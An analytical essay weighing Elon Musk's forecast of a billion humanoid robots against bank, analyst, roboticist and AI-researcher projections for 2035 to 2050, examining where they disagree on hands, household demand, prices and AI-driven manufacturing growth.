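Goldman's last two revisions each multiplied its forecast for 2035 shipments by between four and five. Another revision of that size would bring the forecast to about 30 million, almost exactly what the Bank of America extrapolation gives for that year. Reaching the 240 million that Musk's prediction requires would take more than two such revisions in total. So even if analysts are as wrong about the next decade as they were about the last few years, Musk's prediction would still be much too high.

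Past errors may also be a weaker guide to the future than they seem, because entertainers, researchers and data collectors bought most of the extra robots, and those markets are small. Chen reported that Morgan Stanley expects full-size humanoids, which are closer to what Musk described, to rise from 30% of Chinese shipments in 2026 to 70% in 2028, but this has yet to happen. Analysts also sometimes overestimate new products that excite them. In 2016 Goldman Sachs expected virtual and augmented reality to become an $80 billion market by 2025, but headset sales fell far short of what that would have required.

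Banks also have a reason to be enthusiastic, because they earn fees when robot companies raise money and their clients trade the shares of robot makers and parts suppliers. Goldman Sachs (2024) warned readers of its humanoid research that it does business, or hopes to, with companies its analysts cover, and may therefore have a conflict of interest. Market-research firms sell reports to companies in the same industry. These incentives should push forecasts up, so it is more telling that the forecasts are still far below Musk's.

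These forecasts are also very uncertain. Barclays expects a humanoid market of between $30 billion and $200 billion in 2035, according to iStart's *AI gets physical*. At about $21,000 each, the average price implied by Goldman's forecast, that would be 1.4 million to 9.4 million robots a year.

### Roboticists, researchers and investors

Many roboticists are more cautious than the banks. Губайловский reports in *Будет ли на Земле 1 миллиард роботов-гуманоидов к 2050 году* that they doubt even the 2050 date, because teaching a machine to act reliably in an unpredictable physical world has proved much harder than teaching a chatbot to talk.

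Rodney Brooks publishes a scorecard of his technology predictions every January. In the 2026 edition, he predicted that the hands of robots in real use would remain far worse than human hands beyond 2036. He also expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous to work close to people unless engineers find a new kind of mechanical design. In his first list, from 2018, he predicted that no robot able to get around almost any American home would be on sale before 2030, and no affordable one before 2035.

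If he is right about hands, humanoids won't be able to do most household chores. Few households would pay $20,000 for such a robot, so Musk's billion would be out of reach. Millions of humanoids could still carry boxes and load machines, and the banks' forecasts for 2035 might be about right.

Economists outside the banks have raised similar doubts. In *Are humanoid robots creepy?*, an article for the consultancy Oxford Economics, Cone and McLoughlin (2025) pointed out that one prominent prototype still needed a remote human operator and that makers were struggling to perfect the hands. They did not give their own forecast of the number of robots.

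The largest survey of AI researchers covered machines' abilities, not the number of robots. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047, eleven years after Musk's deadline, but his prediction doesn't require robots that are better than people at everything.

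The survey is weak evidence by now. Its 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one researchers gave a year before, and AI has improved a lot since. The answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the combined answer was a 50% chance by 2116.

Some technology investors expect a billion humanoid robots, but later than Musk does. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who backed OpenAI early, predicted in 2024 that there could be a billion two-legged robots in about 25 years, which is close to Morgan Stanley's forecast. David Holz guessed that it would happen in the 2040s, and Musk agreed with him in 2024.

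People who expect superintelligent AI within a few years come closest to Musk's date. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which the world is producing a million robots a month at the end of 2028. If output then doubled every year, the total would pass a billion in late 2034, nearly two years before Musk's deadline. In the same team's later scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments don't intervene. If robot production were delayed by the same amount as superintelligence, the total would reach a billion in late 2036 or 2037. These dates are extrapolations from the scenarios, and many of the robots in them wouldn't be humanoid.

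### What they disagree about

Much of the disagreement is about when robots will be able to do a wide range of jobs with their hands. Goldman Sachs expects factories and businesses to spend 2027 to 2029 finding out whether humanoids are worth using, and large-scale sales to begin between 2030 and 2035, according to 东方财富网's *高盛：具身智能行业或在2030—2035年迎商业化拐点* (2026). Morgan Stanley wrote in 2025 that a general-purpose household humanoid would need about another decade of progress in hardware and AI. One of its analysts gave a looser estimate for household robots of "maybe five years, 10" in a discussion the bank published.

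For Musk's prediction to come true, humanoids would have to come into wide use sooner. With steady growth toward his figure, there would already be 4 million at the end of 2030, more than customers would buy just for trials. Omdia considers hands with a sense of touch the main obstacle to wider use. It classifies less than 1% of today's humanoids as consumer products and doesn't expect that share to change much in the next few years.

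Forecasters also disagree about how many humanoids will be in homes. Morgan Stanley's forecast of a billion humanoids includes about 930 million at work and only 80 million in homes. It expects one in ten American households to own one in 2050, including a third of those with incomes above $200,000. Bank of America expected 3 billion humanoids by 2060, most of them in homes. Musk's idea that everyone will want one is close to Bank of America's view of demand, but he expects that demand to have a large effect more than twenty years earlier.

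Price alone doesn't explain the gap between Musk's prediction and Goldman's forecast. Goldman expects sales of only 6.5 million robots in 2035, even though its forecast implies an average price of about $21,000, which is within the range Musk gives for Optimus.

In 2025 Morgan Stanley assumed a high price for humanoids in rich countries of $200,000, falling to $150,000 by 2028 and $50,000 by 2050, with prices as low as $15,000 in poorer countries. The more capable full-size humanoids already average about $53,000, although makers sell most of them in China. The bank's newer forecast for China also implies lower prices. Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* gives a market of $15 billion in 2030, or about $34,000 a robot. Since 2025, Morgan Stanley has not changed its 2050 forecasts of a billion humanoids overall and 302.3 million in China. It should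 probably bring both dates forward if it recalculates with current prices.

Forecasters disagree most about whether AI will speed up manufacturing. Goldman's forecast growth rate falls after 2030, as it would for an ordinary product whose makers have to build factories and find customers. Morgan Stanley warned in May that Chinese companies might build too many factories. People who expect superintelligence think AI will make growth accelerate at about the same time. If they are right, the banks' forecasts for 2035 will be far too low. Otherwise, even Bank of America's growth rate would leave the world almost 900 million robots short of one billion.
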